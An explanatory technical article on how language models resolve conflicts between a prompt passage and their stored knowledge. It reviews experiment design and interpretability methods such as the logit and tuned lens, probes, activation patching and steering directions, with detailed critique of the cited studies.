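# How a conflict between context and stored knowledge moves through a transformer's layers and generated tokens

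## Two sources of an answer, and the grid of layers and tokens

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, to fit a very large body of text, and the weights end up storing many facts. When a user asks the model a question, the answer can come from this stored knowledge or from the text in the prompt. The two usually agree. When they support different answers, researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

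Suppose a prompt contains a passage stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, followed by a question about where the tower is. Rome is the context answer, which the prompt supports, and Paris is the memory answer, which the model gives when the passage is absent. A memory answer can be wrong if it is out of date or the model learned the fact incorrectly. Most papers call stored knowledge "parametric" because it is held in the model's parameters (its weights).

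The Eiffel Tower example comes from an older kind of experiment, in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the tower in Rome instead of Paris. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this work, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the same two cities to study such edits. In a context-memory conflict, only the prompt changes, not the weights, so both cities remain available to the model at once.

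### Building a conflict

An experimenter first has to find out what the model answers unaided. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) put each question to the model without any passage and recorded the answer. They then used a second model, which judges whether one text implies another, to discard the questions on which that answer did not contradict the passage. Finally, they asked the remaining questions again with the passage. In one case, about the illness Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, the model answered malaria from memory, while the passage correctly gave cholera.

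A single unaided answer is weak evidence of stored knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025, *Task Matters*) therefore counted a fact as the model's own only if the model gave the same answer under every rewording of the question and also rejected the rival answer. They worried particularly about yes/no questions, because models tend to agree with whatever the question asserts. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026, *Choosing a Side is not Enough*) kept a multiple-choice question only if each of their five models answered it correctly at least 80 percent of the time, which left 86 of the 150 sampled questions. Without such a check, missing knowledge looks like a preference for the passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026, *Memory vs. Context?*) found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of a single book in their test set unaided, so when one of these models repeats a false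 author from the prompt, the prompt is not in conflict with a stored answer.

Researchers can obtain the contradicting passage in several ways. The easiest is to swap one name in an existing text, but this can produce odd results. In an example that Kortukov and colleagues reprint from earlier work, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven in a passage that otherwise describes Saint Peter. A language model can also write a fluent passage around the false claim. Kortukov and colleagues used real documents that corrected the model's mistakes, and the three models in their main results kept the memory answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Earlier work with swapped names had reported as much as 75 percent on one set of news questions. The quality of the passages probably explains part of that gap, but the facts also differed. Kortukov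 and colleagues tested facts that the models got wrong without a document, and a model's memory of such facts is likely to be weak.

Some answers match neither source. On average, 21 percent of the answers from Llama2-7B, the smallest model Kortukov and colleagues tested, differed from the memory answer but were still incorrect. A measure that compares only Rome with Paris misses runs in which the model answers Milan.

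A good design also needs a control without a conflict. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) pairs each conflict with a conflict-free version that has the same question and number of passages, so extra text alone cannot explain a change in the answer. For the tower, the control would be a passage of similar length and style that places it in Paris.

### Which source wins

Recent models usually give the context answer, though how often they do so varies widely. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on multiple-choice questions. The models chose the context answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose passages make openly absurd claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the memory answer more often than the other three. Only about a third of all responses mentioned that the passage contradicted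 anything. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the context answer the higher probability in 88 percent of cases on one standard dataset and 98 percent on another.

The task has the most influence on which source a model's answer comes from. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models the same false sentences under two different instructions. When told to use only the document, all five gave the context answer every time. Told instead to use their own knowledge, they still gave the context answer in 6 percent (GPT-5.5) to 71 percent (DeepSeek V3) of cases. Sun and colleagues found that telling a model to use its own knowledge gives limited protection when the passage is plausible. Given such an instruction, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with its stored knowledge, 71.8 percent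 when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly. When the task is to turn supplied data into prose, the conflict has little effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) reports that texts written from false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts written from true data. When a different language model judged the texts, the effect was three to four times larger, which is still small.

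The form of the evidence also affects how often a model follows the context. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The passage raised the share of context answers on all 31 of their models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Changing a few words can also have a large effect. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that stated the wrong colour for familiar things. The model followed the claim 14 percent of the time when it was presented as an unverified rumour and 90 percent of the time when the prompt included the word "definitely".

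How well the model has learned the fact also matters, but less consistently. Jeripity Venkata had each model state its own answer before showing it the contradicting sentence. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the context answer on 84.6 percent of questions about obscure subjects and 53.8 percent of those about famous ones. GPT-5.5 showed a similar drop, from 94.6 to 71.0 percent. The models' unaided answers were correct on only 40 to 62 percent of the questions, depending on the model, so some of the answers they abandoned may have been little more than guesses. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of 31 models were, as expected, more resistant for countries that appear often in text, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern.

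The wording of a question can determine whether a model answers from context or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false capital in the prompt and then asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format, and Qwen3-14B never gave the memory answer. When they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the memory answer 95 percent of the time. They fed all models raw text, without the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models normally receive, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, any claim that a model is "stubborn" or "compliant" has to specify the prompt format.

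All of these figures count final answers, so they cannot show at what point in the computation Rome overtook Paris, or whether Paris was ever ahead. To find out, researchers read the model's internal states. In practice, this requires open-weight models, most of them far smaller than the commercial systems above.

### Inside a decoder transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder transformers or close relatives. These models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 34 layers. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

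Each layer has two main parts, and both add their output to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which leaves out some details such as normalisation, the update is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of the MLP block, a small network also known as the feed-forward block. Because every layer adds to the sum and none starts afresh, researchers call the running total the residual stream. A contribution toward Paris from layer 15 stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels or outweighs it.

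Attention moves information between positions. At each token, it brings in a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, so the final token of the question can receive "Rome" from the passage. The MLP block works on one position at a time and can use information from other positions only after attention has brought it in. Information moves only forward through the text, so the prediction of token $j+1$ can depend only on tokens 0 to $j$ (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024).

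*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), an influential account of factual recall, proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve a stored fact at the last token of the subject, here "Tower", and that attention in higher layers then copies it to the end of the prompt. If that is right, Paris and Rome both reach the final token through attention, Paris from the name of the tower and Rome from the passage, so it is too simple to assign the context answer to attention and the memory answer to the MLP blocks.

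After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the newest token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has made them more even or less even. If Paris has a probability of 0.6 and Rome 0.3, greedy decoding always gives Paris, while sampling without a temperature adjustment gives Rome about three times in ten. Sun et al. and Fouilhé et al. both used greedy decoding, which makes results repeatable, but the chosen word alone doesn't show how probable the alternative was.

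### The grid

The hidden states form a grid, with the layers stacked from bottom to top and the tokens running from left to right. Each column holds everything the model computes at one token position. *MicroLens* (2026) shows part of such a grid for Gemma-3-4B and a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Each cell is labelled with the word that a reading method assigns to its hidden state. This prompt contains no passage that conflicts with stored knowledge, but the grid shows information moving both up through the layers and across the tokens. "Texas" becomes readable in the Dallas column at layer 6 and in the last token's column at layer 23, where "Austin" appears three layers later. These layer numbers depend on the reading method. Across a set of similar prompts, an older method could not read the state's name in the city's column until about layer 22, so tracing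 whether a model leans toward Rome or Paris first requires choosing a measure.

Generation adds columns to the right of the grid. One generation step is a pass through all the layers that ends in the choice of one new token. In the first step, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer from the column above the last prompt token. The model then appends that token to the text, where it gets its own column, and uses that column to produce the second token.

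If the prompt ends with "Answer in one word" and the city's name is a single token, the first generation step determines the answer. The model has to finish weighing Rome against Paris by the top of one column, though that column can draw on the prompt columns to its left. Most experiments on conflict use this setup because it is convenient to examine one position and compare two candidate words.

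A full-sentence answer spreads the same choice over several steps. Suppose each word is one token and the model writes "The tower stands in the centre of" before it names a city.

| Generation step | Newest token in the text | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | last token of the prompt | The |
| 2 | The | tower |
| 3 | tower | stands |
| 4 | stands | in |
| 5 | in | the |
| 6 | the | centre |
| 7 | centre | of |
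| 8 | of | Rome or Paris |

In Gemma-3-4B these eight columns contain 272 hidden states, and the first seven columns end in words that suit either city. With the same visible text, the hidden states may favour Rome from the first step, switch between the cities along the way, or favour neither until step 8. If the answer instead began "Contrary to the passage, the tower stands in", the opening words would make Rome unlikely several steps before any city appears. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) therefore estimates the contribution of each source separately at every token of a generated explanation, since a single value for the whole answer would average such changes away.

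The grid divides the problem into two questions. The first is which layers strengthen or weaken Rome and Paris within a single column, and which attention and MLP outputs are responsible. The second is how information passes from one column to the next. It can pass through the chosen token, which becomes part of the text the model reads at the next step. It can also pass through attention, which reads what the model computed at earlier tokens (stored in practice in a key-value cache). Attention could therefore carry a preference for Rome forward even when the chosen token is as neutral as "the".

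## How a leaning toward one source is read from a hidden state

At the top of a column, a leaning is easy to measure. Subtract the logit for Paris from the logit for Rome:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{Rome}} - z_{\text{Paris}}$$

Softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so $e^{\Delta}$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 2 makes Rome about 7.4 times as probable as Paris, whether the two cities together have 90 percent of the probability or 1 percent. Lower in the column, the hidden state is a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers, with no logits to compare. Researchers have several ways to compare the two answers using that vector. Some can show only that the hidden state contains information about an answer, while others can show that the model's answer depends on that information.

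### Decoding a middle layer with the output head

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It takes the hidden state at one position, normalises it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the same matrix that produces the model's real logits:

$$z^{l} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^{l})$$

The method produces a full set of logits at every layer, from which $\Delta$ can be calculated. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. A $\Delta$ of 2 at layer 20 therefore means that the model would favour Rome if the later layers added nothing.

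*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) made this comparison in GPT-2 by tracking the logits of the true word and a false word from the prompt at every layer and token position. In early layers, the true word was most readable at the subject of the sentence, and the false word was most readable where the prompt stated it. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), states the method's assumption that the residual stream gradually converges on the final prediction.

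In some models this assumption fails badly. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. The lens is also systematically biased toward some words. Averaged over a large sample of text, its predictions differed from the model's final ones by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If the lens scores "Paris" too highly at some layer, the model will seem to lean toward memory there on every prompt. Subtracting the reading taken on a matched prompt without a conflict removes this bias if it is constant.

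Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. For each layer they trained a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ that convert the hidden state into the format the output head expects:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{l}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)$$

A learned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction, not the correct answer, so training does little to teach it facts that the model lacks. It can be much more accurate than the plain lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the plain lens decoded the middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned lens, which also made the computation visible six layers earlier.

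Tuned lens readings from early layers need careful interpretation too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that very common words dominate the lens's top predictions there. The paper's checks suggest that this reflects what early layers contain and is not a by-product of training the lens. Even so, an early lead for the more common of two city names may reflect word frequency rather than anything about the Eiffel Tower.

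### Training a probe

A linear probe starts from labelled examples. The researcher runs many prompts, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, gives each one a label, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes close to the label, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is an estimated probability that the label applies. Since the probe learns its own weights for each layer, the hidden state doesn't have to be in the output head's format, and the label can be a property that no single word expresses.

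What a probe measures depends on how its training prompts are labeled. A researcher could label them by whether the passage contradicts stored knowledge, by whether the model goes on to answer Rome, or by whether the prompt told the model to trust the passage. A probe trained on the first kind of label can detect the contradiction perfectly without showing which source the model leans toward. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trained probes of the first kind on models that read both images and text, to detect whether a conflict was active at each generated token. In the middle-to-late layers of two 7B models, the probes reached an AUC above 93 percent for two of the three kinds of conflict. Given one token with such a conflict and one without, a probe would score the token with the conflict higher more than 93 times in 100.

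Probes mislead mainly by picking up a feature that correlates with the label. If a language model wrote all the contradicting passages and people wrote all the controls, a probe could score well by recognising the style. Matched controls reduce this risk, as does testing the probe on prompts in a new format. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes another practical limit. Researchers must fix the classes in advance, so a probe trained only on Rome and Paris cannot output Milan.

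One precaution is to use methods that fail for different reasons. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) applied probes and the logit lens to prompts in which some worked examples followed a corrupted rule. If the two methods agreed, a problem with the output format could not be the only explanation, though both methods only read the state and do not change it.

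### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests how replacing an activation affects the model's answer. It needs two prompts, a source and a target, that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the source prompt and stores an activation, which can be a whole hidden state or the output of one attention or MLP block. The researcher then runs the target prompt, replaces the corresponding activation with the stored one, runs the remaining layers, and measures the change in $\Delta$ or in the answer's probability. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the stored activation was enough to change it.

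How to interpret the result depends on the pair of prompts. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of pair, built around passages that state a false capital for France.

| What differs | Source prompt | Target prompt | Effect of a successful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of France? | Passage says London; follow it; capital of France? | London becomes Paris |
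| Memory answer | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of France? | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of Italy? | Rome becomes Paris |
| Context answer | Passage says London; follow it; capital of France? | Passage says Rome; follow it; capital of France? | Rome becomes London |

They also ran the first pair in the opposite direction. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to obey such instructions, and patched only the attention outputs at the last token. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer in either direction.

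A patch copies everything the activation contains, so if the two prompts also differ in length or tone, it transfers traces of those differences too. Replacing the activations in every layer reproduces the source run, so a large enough patch always works. The result is informative when patching a few layers is enough. Even then, the patched run may combine states that never occur together in ordinary use.

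Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses patching to read a hidden state. It inserts the state into a different prompt that encourages the model to put the state's content into words. The researcher chooses the new prompt, the position and layer at which to insert the state, the model that processes it, and a mapping function to convert the state first if necessary. The logit lens is the special case that inserts the state unchanged at the last layer, in the original prompt.

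One version gives the model a prompt that repeats each sample word, then inserts the hidden state where the next word would go. The model then tends to repeat the word that the state represents. From layer 10 upward, this method predicted the final output better than the logit lens or the tuned lens in all four models tested, which had between 6 and 13 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues used it to track the probabilities of the two answers through the middle layers.

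The layers after the insertion point can add information that the inserted hidden state did not contain. Suppose a researcher inserts a hidden state for "France" into the prompt "The capital of X is" and the model produces "Paris". The state may have encoded only the country, and the later layers may have retrieved the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the remaining computation. The problem is acute in a study of context and memory, because decoding the state may itself retrieve the answer stored in memory.

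### One direction for the choice between sources

Patching a whole activation shows where something relevant is, but leaves thousands of numbers to explain. Minder and colleagues asked whether a single direction in the hidden state could account for the choice. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 and let $P = uu^\top$, the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying along $u$. Any hidden state then splits into two parts:

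$$h = (I - P)h + u(u \cdot h)$$

The number $u \cdot h$ says how far the state extends along $u$, and $(I-P)h$ is everything else.

To find $u$, they took pairs of prompts with the same passage and question but opposite instructions. They replaced this one number in the target run with the number from the source run and left the rest of the state alone:

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - P)h_t + u(u \cdot h_s)$$

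Training adjusted $u$, with the model's weights frozen, to maximize the probability of the source run's answer. The loss was the average of $-\log \tilde{p}(a_s)$, where $a_s$ is the source answer and $\tilde{p}$ is the probability after the swap. A direction achieves a low loss only if changing that one number changes the answer, which is a much stricter requirement than a probe has to meet.

They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the number by hand at layer 16, to +6 for context and −6 for memory. The model gave the right answer under both settings on 83 percent of questions, compared with 95 percent with the written instruction. A model that always followed the passage would score zero on this test. The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 73 percent, well above the written instruction. The same procedure found effective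 directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Steering worked better when the passage stated the answer outright than when the model had to reason from it.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) also steered the choice of source with a single direction, in four models. Steering worked best in roughly the layers where the hidden states for the two choices were furthest apart in angle, and had a weaker effect in very early and very late layers. One direction is evidently enough to push many answers toward either source.

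Measuring how strongly each source is present is another matter. Suppose that a hidden state contains an amount $c$ of context information along one direction, $u_c$, and an amount $p$ of memory information along a perpendicular direction, $u_p$. A single measuring direction $v$ returns

$$v \cdot h = ac + bp, \qquad a = v \cdot u_c,\quad b = v \cdot u_p$$

The reading stays the same if $c$ rises by any amount $\delta$ and $p$ falls by $a\delta/b$. For a direction that contrasts the sources equally, $v = (u_c - u_p)/\sqrt{2}$, the reading is $(c - p)/\sqrt{2}$. It is zero when $c$ and $p$ are both 5, so that Rome and Paris both have strong support, and when they are both 0.1, so that neither has much.

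*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* states this argument as a theorem. The argument is sound, but it is easy to read too much into it. It assumes that the state holds two quantities and shows that one number cannot recover both. By the same algebra, two numbers would not be enough if the state held three quantities. The argument also doesn't refute Minder and colleagues, who trained their direction on the instruction to follow or ignore the passage and didn't present it as a measure of each source's strength.

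### Two directions and their shares

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein wanted to cover cases beyond outright conflict, such as a passage that agrees with memory or supplies half of the answer. They gave the model the same question and passage with three different instructions, "Ignore the context", "Only consider the context" and "Consider the context", each followed by "in answering the query". The third was meant to let the model use both the passage and its memory, but it mentions only the context, so it is hardly a neutral baseline.

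They first located the relevant layers by swapping activations between the "both" run and each of the other two. A layer qualified if the swap raised the probability of the intended answer above a set threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 13 to 18 qualified for the memory answer at a threshold of 0.65, and layers 15 to 17 qualified for the context answer at 0.60. The thresholds for Gemma-2-9B were 0.75 for the memory answer and 0.85 for the context answer, so the criterion for an "important layer" differs between the two models.

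Next they learned $u_c$ and $u_p$, two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Write $h$ for the hidden state under the "both" instruction, $h^{c}$ for the one under "only consider" and $h^{p}$ for the one under "ignore". With $P = u_c u_c^\top + u_p u_p^\top$, the two patched states are

$$\tilde{h}^{p} = (I-P)h + u_c(u_c \cdot h) + u_p(u_p \cdot h^{p})$$

$$\tilde{h}^{c} = (I-P)h + u_c(u_c \cdot h^{c}) + u_p(u_p \cdot h)$$

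Each changes one number and keeps the other. Training minimised two objectives in turn over $N$ examples:

$$J_p = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \tilde{p}\big(\text{memory answer}_n \mid \tilde{h}^{p}_n\big)$$

$$J_c = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \tilde{p}\big(\text{context answer}_n \mid \tilde{h}^{c}_n\big)$$

$J_p$ is low when importing only the memory number makes the memory answer probable, and $J_c$ is low when importing only the context number does the same for the context answer.

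To read a new hidden state, Islam and colleagues take the absolute size of each projection, $c = |u_c \cdot h|$ and $p = |u_p \cdot h|$, and convert the pair into shares:

$$\alpha^{c} = \frac{c}{c+p}, \qquad \alpha^{p} = \frac{p}{c+p}$$

For one set of responses containing unsupported claims, the averages were about $c = 1.86$ and $p = 2.23$. Their sum is 4.09, which gives a context share of 0.45 and a memory share of 0.55. (The paper prints 0.46 and 0.54. An average of many shares need not equal the share calculated from two averages, which may explain the gap.)

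If both numbers double, to 3.72 and 4.46, the shares stay at 0.45 and 0.55, although each source registers twice as strongly. Dividing by the total removes the distinction between "both strong" and "both weak" that the second direction was supposed to supply. The paper's own check with varying amounts of context shows this effect in real data.

| Context supplied | $c$ | $p$ | $c + p$ | Context share |
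|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.72 | 0.51 |

Between the second and third rows, the total rises by 40 percent but the context share rises by only four points. In the first row, which has no context, $c$ is still 0.24, so part of the context reading must come from something other than the passage. A share of 0.5 is therefore not a natural point of balance between context and stored knowledge.

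Absolute values also discard the sign. A projection of −1.86 on $u_c$ counts the same as one of +1.86, though the two states point in opposite directions along that axis. In Minder and colleagues' work, the sign determined the answer, with +6 producing the context answer and −6 the memory answer. It therefore helps to plot the signed projections beside the shares.

### Do two dimensions suffice?

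Islam and colleagues offer a variance calculation as evidence that two dimensions are enough. They collect the hidden states of the answer tokens into a matrix $H$, with one row per example, and apply singular value decomposition to $HH^\top$. This finds perpendicular directions and a strength $\sigma_j$ for each, from strongest to weakest. The proportion explained by the first $r$ directions is then

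$$EV_r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j^2}$$

They report that this reaches 1.0 at $r = 2$ for all three models and all four datasets.

The formula makes that outcome easy to reach because it squares the singular values of $HH^\top$, which are already the squares of those of $H$. If the singular values of $H$ are 10, 5, 3, 3 and 3, the first two directions account for 82 percent of the total in the usual calculation, which uses squares, but 98 percent with fourth powers.

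The paper also does not mention subtracting the average hidden state first. Without that step, the leading direction can largely reflect what all the answers have in common. Transformers tend to have a few dimensions with enormous values, and Belrose and colleagues found that two of these dominate the covariance of the hidden states in Pythia-12B from layer 4 onward. Pythia-12B is a different model, but the result shows that two directions can account for most of the variation without being related to context or memory. The variance calculation never uses $u_c$ and $u_p$, so it cannot show that the dominant directions are the learned ones.

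Readings along a single direction overlapped for passages that agreed with stored knowledge, conflicted with it or were irrelevant to it, which is a fair objection to using one number to tell these situations apart. The readings also averaged close to zero, but this is weaker evidence against using a single direction, because one that gave +6 for half the answers and −6 for the other half would also average zero.

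The method forces the context and memory directions to be perpendicular, so the reported overlap of 0.00 between them on repeated samples is not evidence that the model's real directions are perpendicular. If they are not, the shares mix the two sources. Suppose the true memory direction lies at 60 degrees to $u_c$, and the method places $u_p$ at 90 degrees in the same plane. A state with 2 units of memory information and none from the context would then give $c = 1$ and $p = 1.73$, a context share of 37 percent. The paper lists the forced right angle among its limitations.

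Stored knowledge may span more than one direction in the hidden state. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) found two separate subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B that carry it. One held knowledge about the words at the current position, and the other held knowledge that did not depend on the current token. The paper hypothesizes that MLP blocks write a retrieved fact into a subspace of the first kind, and that attention then moves it to one of the second kind at other positions.

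The better evidence for the two-direction method comes from steering. Islam and colleagues removed the explicit instruction and set $c$ and $p$ by hand at the answer token. The model then gave the same answer as under the instruction in 83 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model, dataset and setting. This shows that the two directions affect answers, but a single direction can steer answers too, so it doesn't show that two is the right number.

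### Information a model holds and information it uses

A hidden state can contain a readable answer that the model never gives. *CoRect* (2026) applied the logit lens to questions that a model got wrong and found cases in which the correct answer had led at earlier layers. In 154 cases, it emerged in the middle layers and was later overtaken, and in another 128 it stayed dominant until the last layer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes more generally that the lens shows what is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses there or eventually outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the lens correlational for the same reason.

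*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* examined the part of the hidden state that the output head barely reads. Shuffling this part in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B cut the rate at which the model preferred the context answer from 88 to 37 percent on one conflict dataset and from 98 to 85 percent on another. Accuracy on three sets of questions asked without a passage fell by at most one point. The model evidently relied on something in this part to follow the passage, even though a logit lens, which uses the output head, would largely miss it.

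Intervening on a hidden state can test whether a reading is connected to the model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions that most influenced the tuned lens's predictions and erased them from the model's hidden states. Erasing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, which is good evidence that the lens draws on features the model uses. A probe that decodes "Rome" from a hidden state needs the same kind of test, where researchers remove or reverse the direction it relies on and check whether the model's answer moves toward "Paris".

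The two-direction method meets this standard better at the answer token than at the tokens before it. Islam and colleagues learned the directions from swaps at the end of the text, then read $c$ and $p$ at every token of an explanation. In one experiment they set both numbers at each step of the response, and the number of responses judged to contain unsupported claims fell from 243 to 193 out of 450. This shows that the intervention as a whole had a causal effect, but not that a memory share of 0.55 at the word "stands" influenced whether the next words led to Rome or to Paris.

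## What the layers do with the conflict at a single token

When the answer is one word, the model must settle on Rome or Paris by the final layer at the last prompt token. In the first layers, the hidden state at that position represents little more than the token itself, often a colon. Three events happen between these points, and papers often treat them as one. The conflict becomes detectable when a probe can detect from the hidden state that the passage contradicts stored knowledge. The hidden state favours a source when it leans toward following the passage or toward following memory. An answer becomes readable when a lens can decode Rome or Paris from the hidden state. These events can happen at different layers. The direction that Minder and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B works for many different questions, so a model could in principle favour the passage before "Rome" is readable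 at any layer.

### Recall starts in the subject's column

Most of the information used at the last token comes from earlier token positions. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao et al., 2024) traced this flow in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models with about 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The prompts had the form "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", and the study kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence.

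In their first experiment, Jin and colleagues picked one part of the prompt, such as the country's name, and set to zero the outputs of the MLP or attention blocks there across about five neighbouring layers. They then measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLP outputs had a large effect, while removing late ones had little or none. At the last token, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers mattered most. The researchers suggest that early MLP blocks add information about France to the columns for its name and that later attention carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

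The experiment is an intervention, so it shows that the answer depends on those early blocks. But it does little to show what they contribute, because zeroing five early layers disturbs every layer above them. The damage would look much the same whether the missing outputs held the fact itself or something more basic that later layers need.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) reports a more targeted experiment on models that also read images. Each model received a sentence that misstated a fact about a person, building or artwork, then the subject's name or picture, and then a question about that fact. The experiment excluded cases in which the model could not identify the subject or did not know the fact. The share of answers from memory depended heavily on whether the subject was named or pictured.

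| Model | Question | Memory answers, subject named | Memory answers, subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Country of a building | 88.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Country of a building | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap on any question. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B still had a 20-point gap when asked which country a building is in. Some facts also produced no gap in models that otherwise had a large one. For example, Gemma-3-12B gave a celebrity's stored birth year in 2.9 percent of cases, whether the prompt had a name or a picture.

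To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues intervened in the columns of the subject, not in the answer column. They measured the margin

$$M = \log P(\text{memory answer}) - \log P(\text{context answer})$$

which for single-token answers is the logit difference $\Delta$ with its sign reversed. Removing the subject's MLP outputs in a sliding window of five layers pushed $M$ toward the context answer when the subject was a picture. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the earliest layers had the largest effect, and in Ministral-3-8B layers 9 to 14 did. With a name in place of the picture, the same removal changed much less.

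That difference could arise because the MLP blocks recall less from a name than from a picture, or because they normally recall as much from a name but recall less when a passage contradicts the fact. To test which, Paraselli and colleagues masked attention from the subject's tokens to the false sentence, from the bottom layer up to a chosen cutoff. They left all other attention intact, so the last token could still attend to "Rome" in the passage. Even so, $M$ jumped toward the memory answer for named subjects. When they repeated the masking but held the subject's MLP outputs at their values from the unmasked run, most of the jump disappeared.

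So the passage affects the answer partly by changing what the MLP blocks write at the subject's name. If "Eiffel Tower" follows a sentence that puts it in Rome, those blocks add less support for Paris. However, the restored outputs came from a run in which the name had attended to the passage, so restoring them could also bring back some support for Rome. This is less of a worry because deleting those outputs for named subjects had a comparatively small effect in the removal experiment. Paraselli and colleagues describe the process as attention detecting a conflict and suppressing recall. Their results establish that recall is reduced, but they don't require a separate detection step, since attending to the passage might alter the name's representation enough to make the usual lookup work less well.

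Masking the passage made little difference when the subject was shown in a picture. Image features take more layers to align with the corresponding text concepts, and by then they may have passed the MLP blocks that recall the fact. Paraselli and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which moves a hidden state from a late layer to an early one. They took the picture's hidden states from the upper half of the model in a run without the false sentence and inserted them at the first layer of a run with it. The share of memory answers fell, eventually to near the level for named subjects. Gemma-3-12B reached that level with states from comparatively early in the upper half, while in Ministral-3-8B the gap narrowed mainly with states from later layers.

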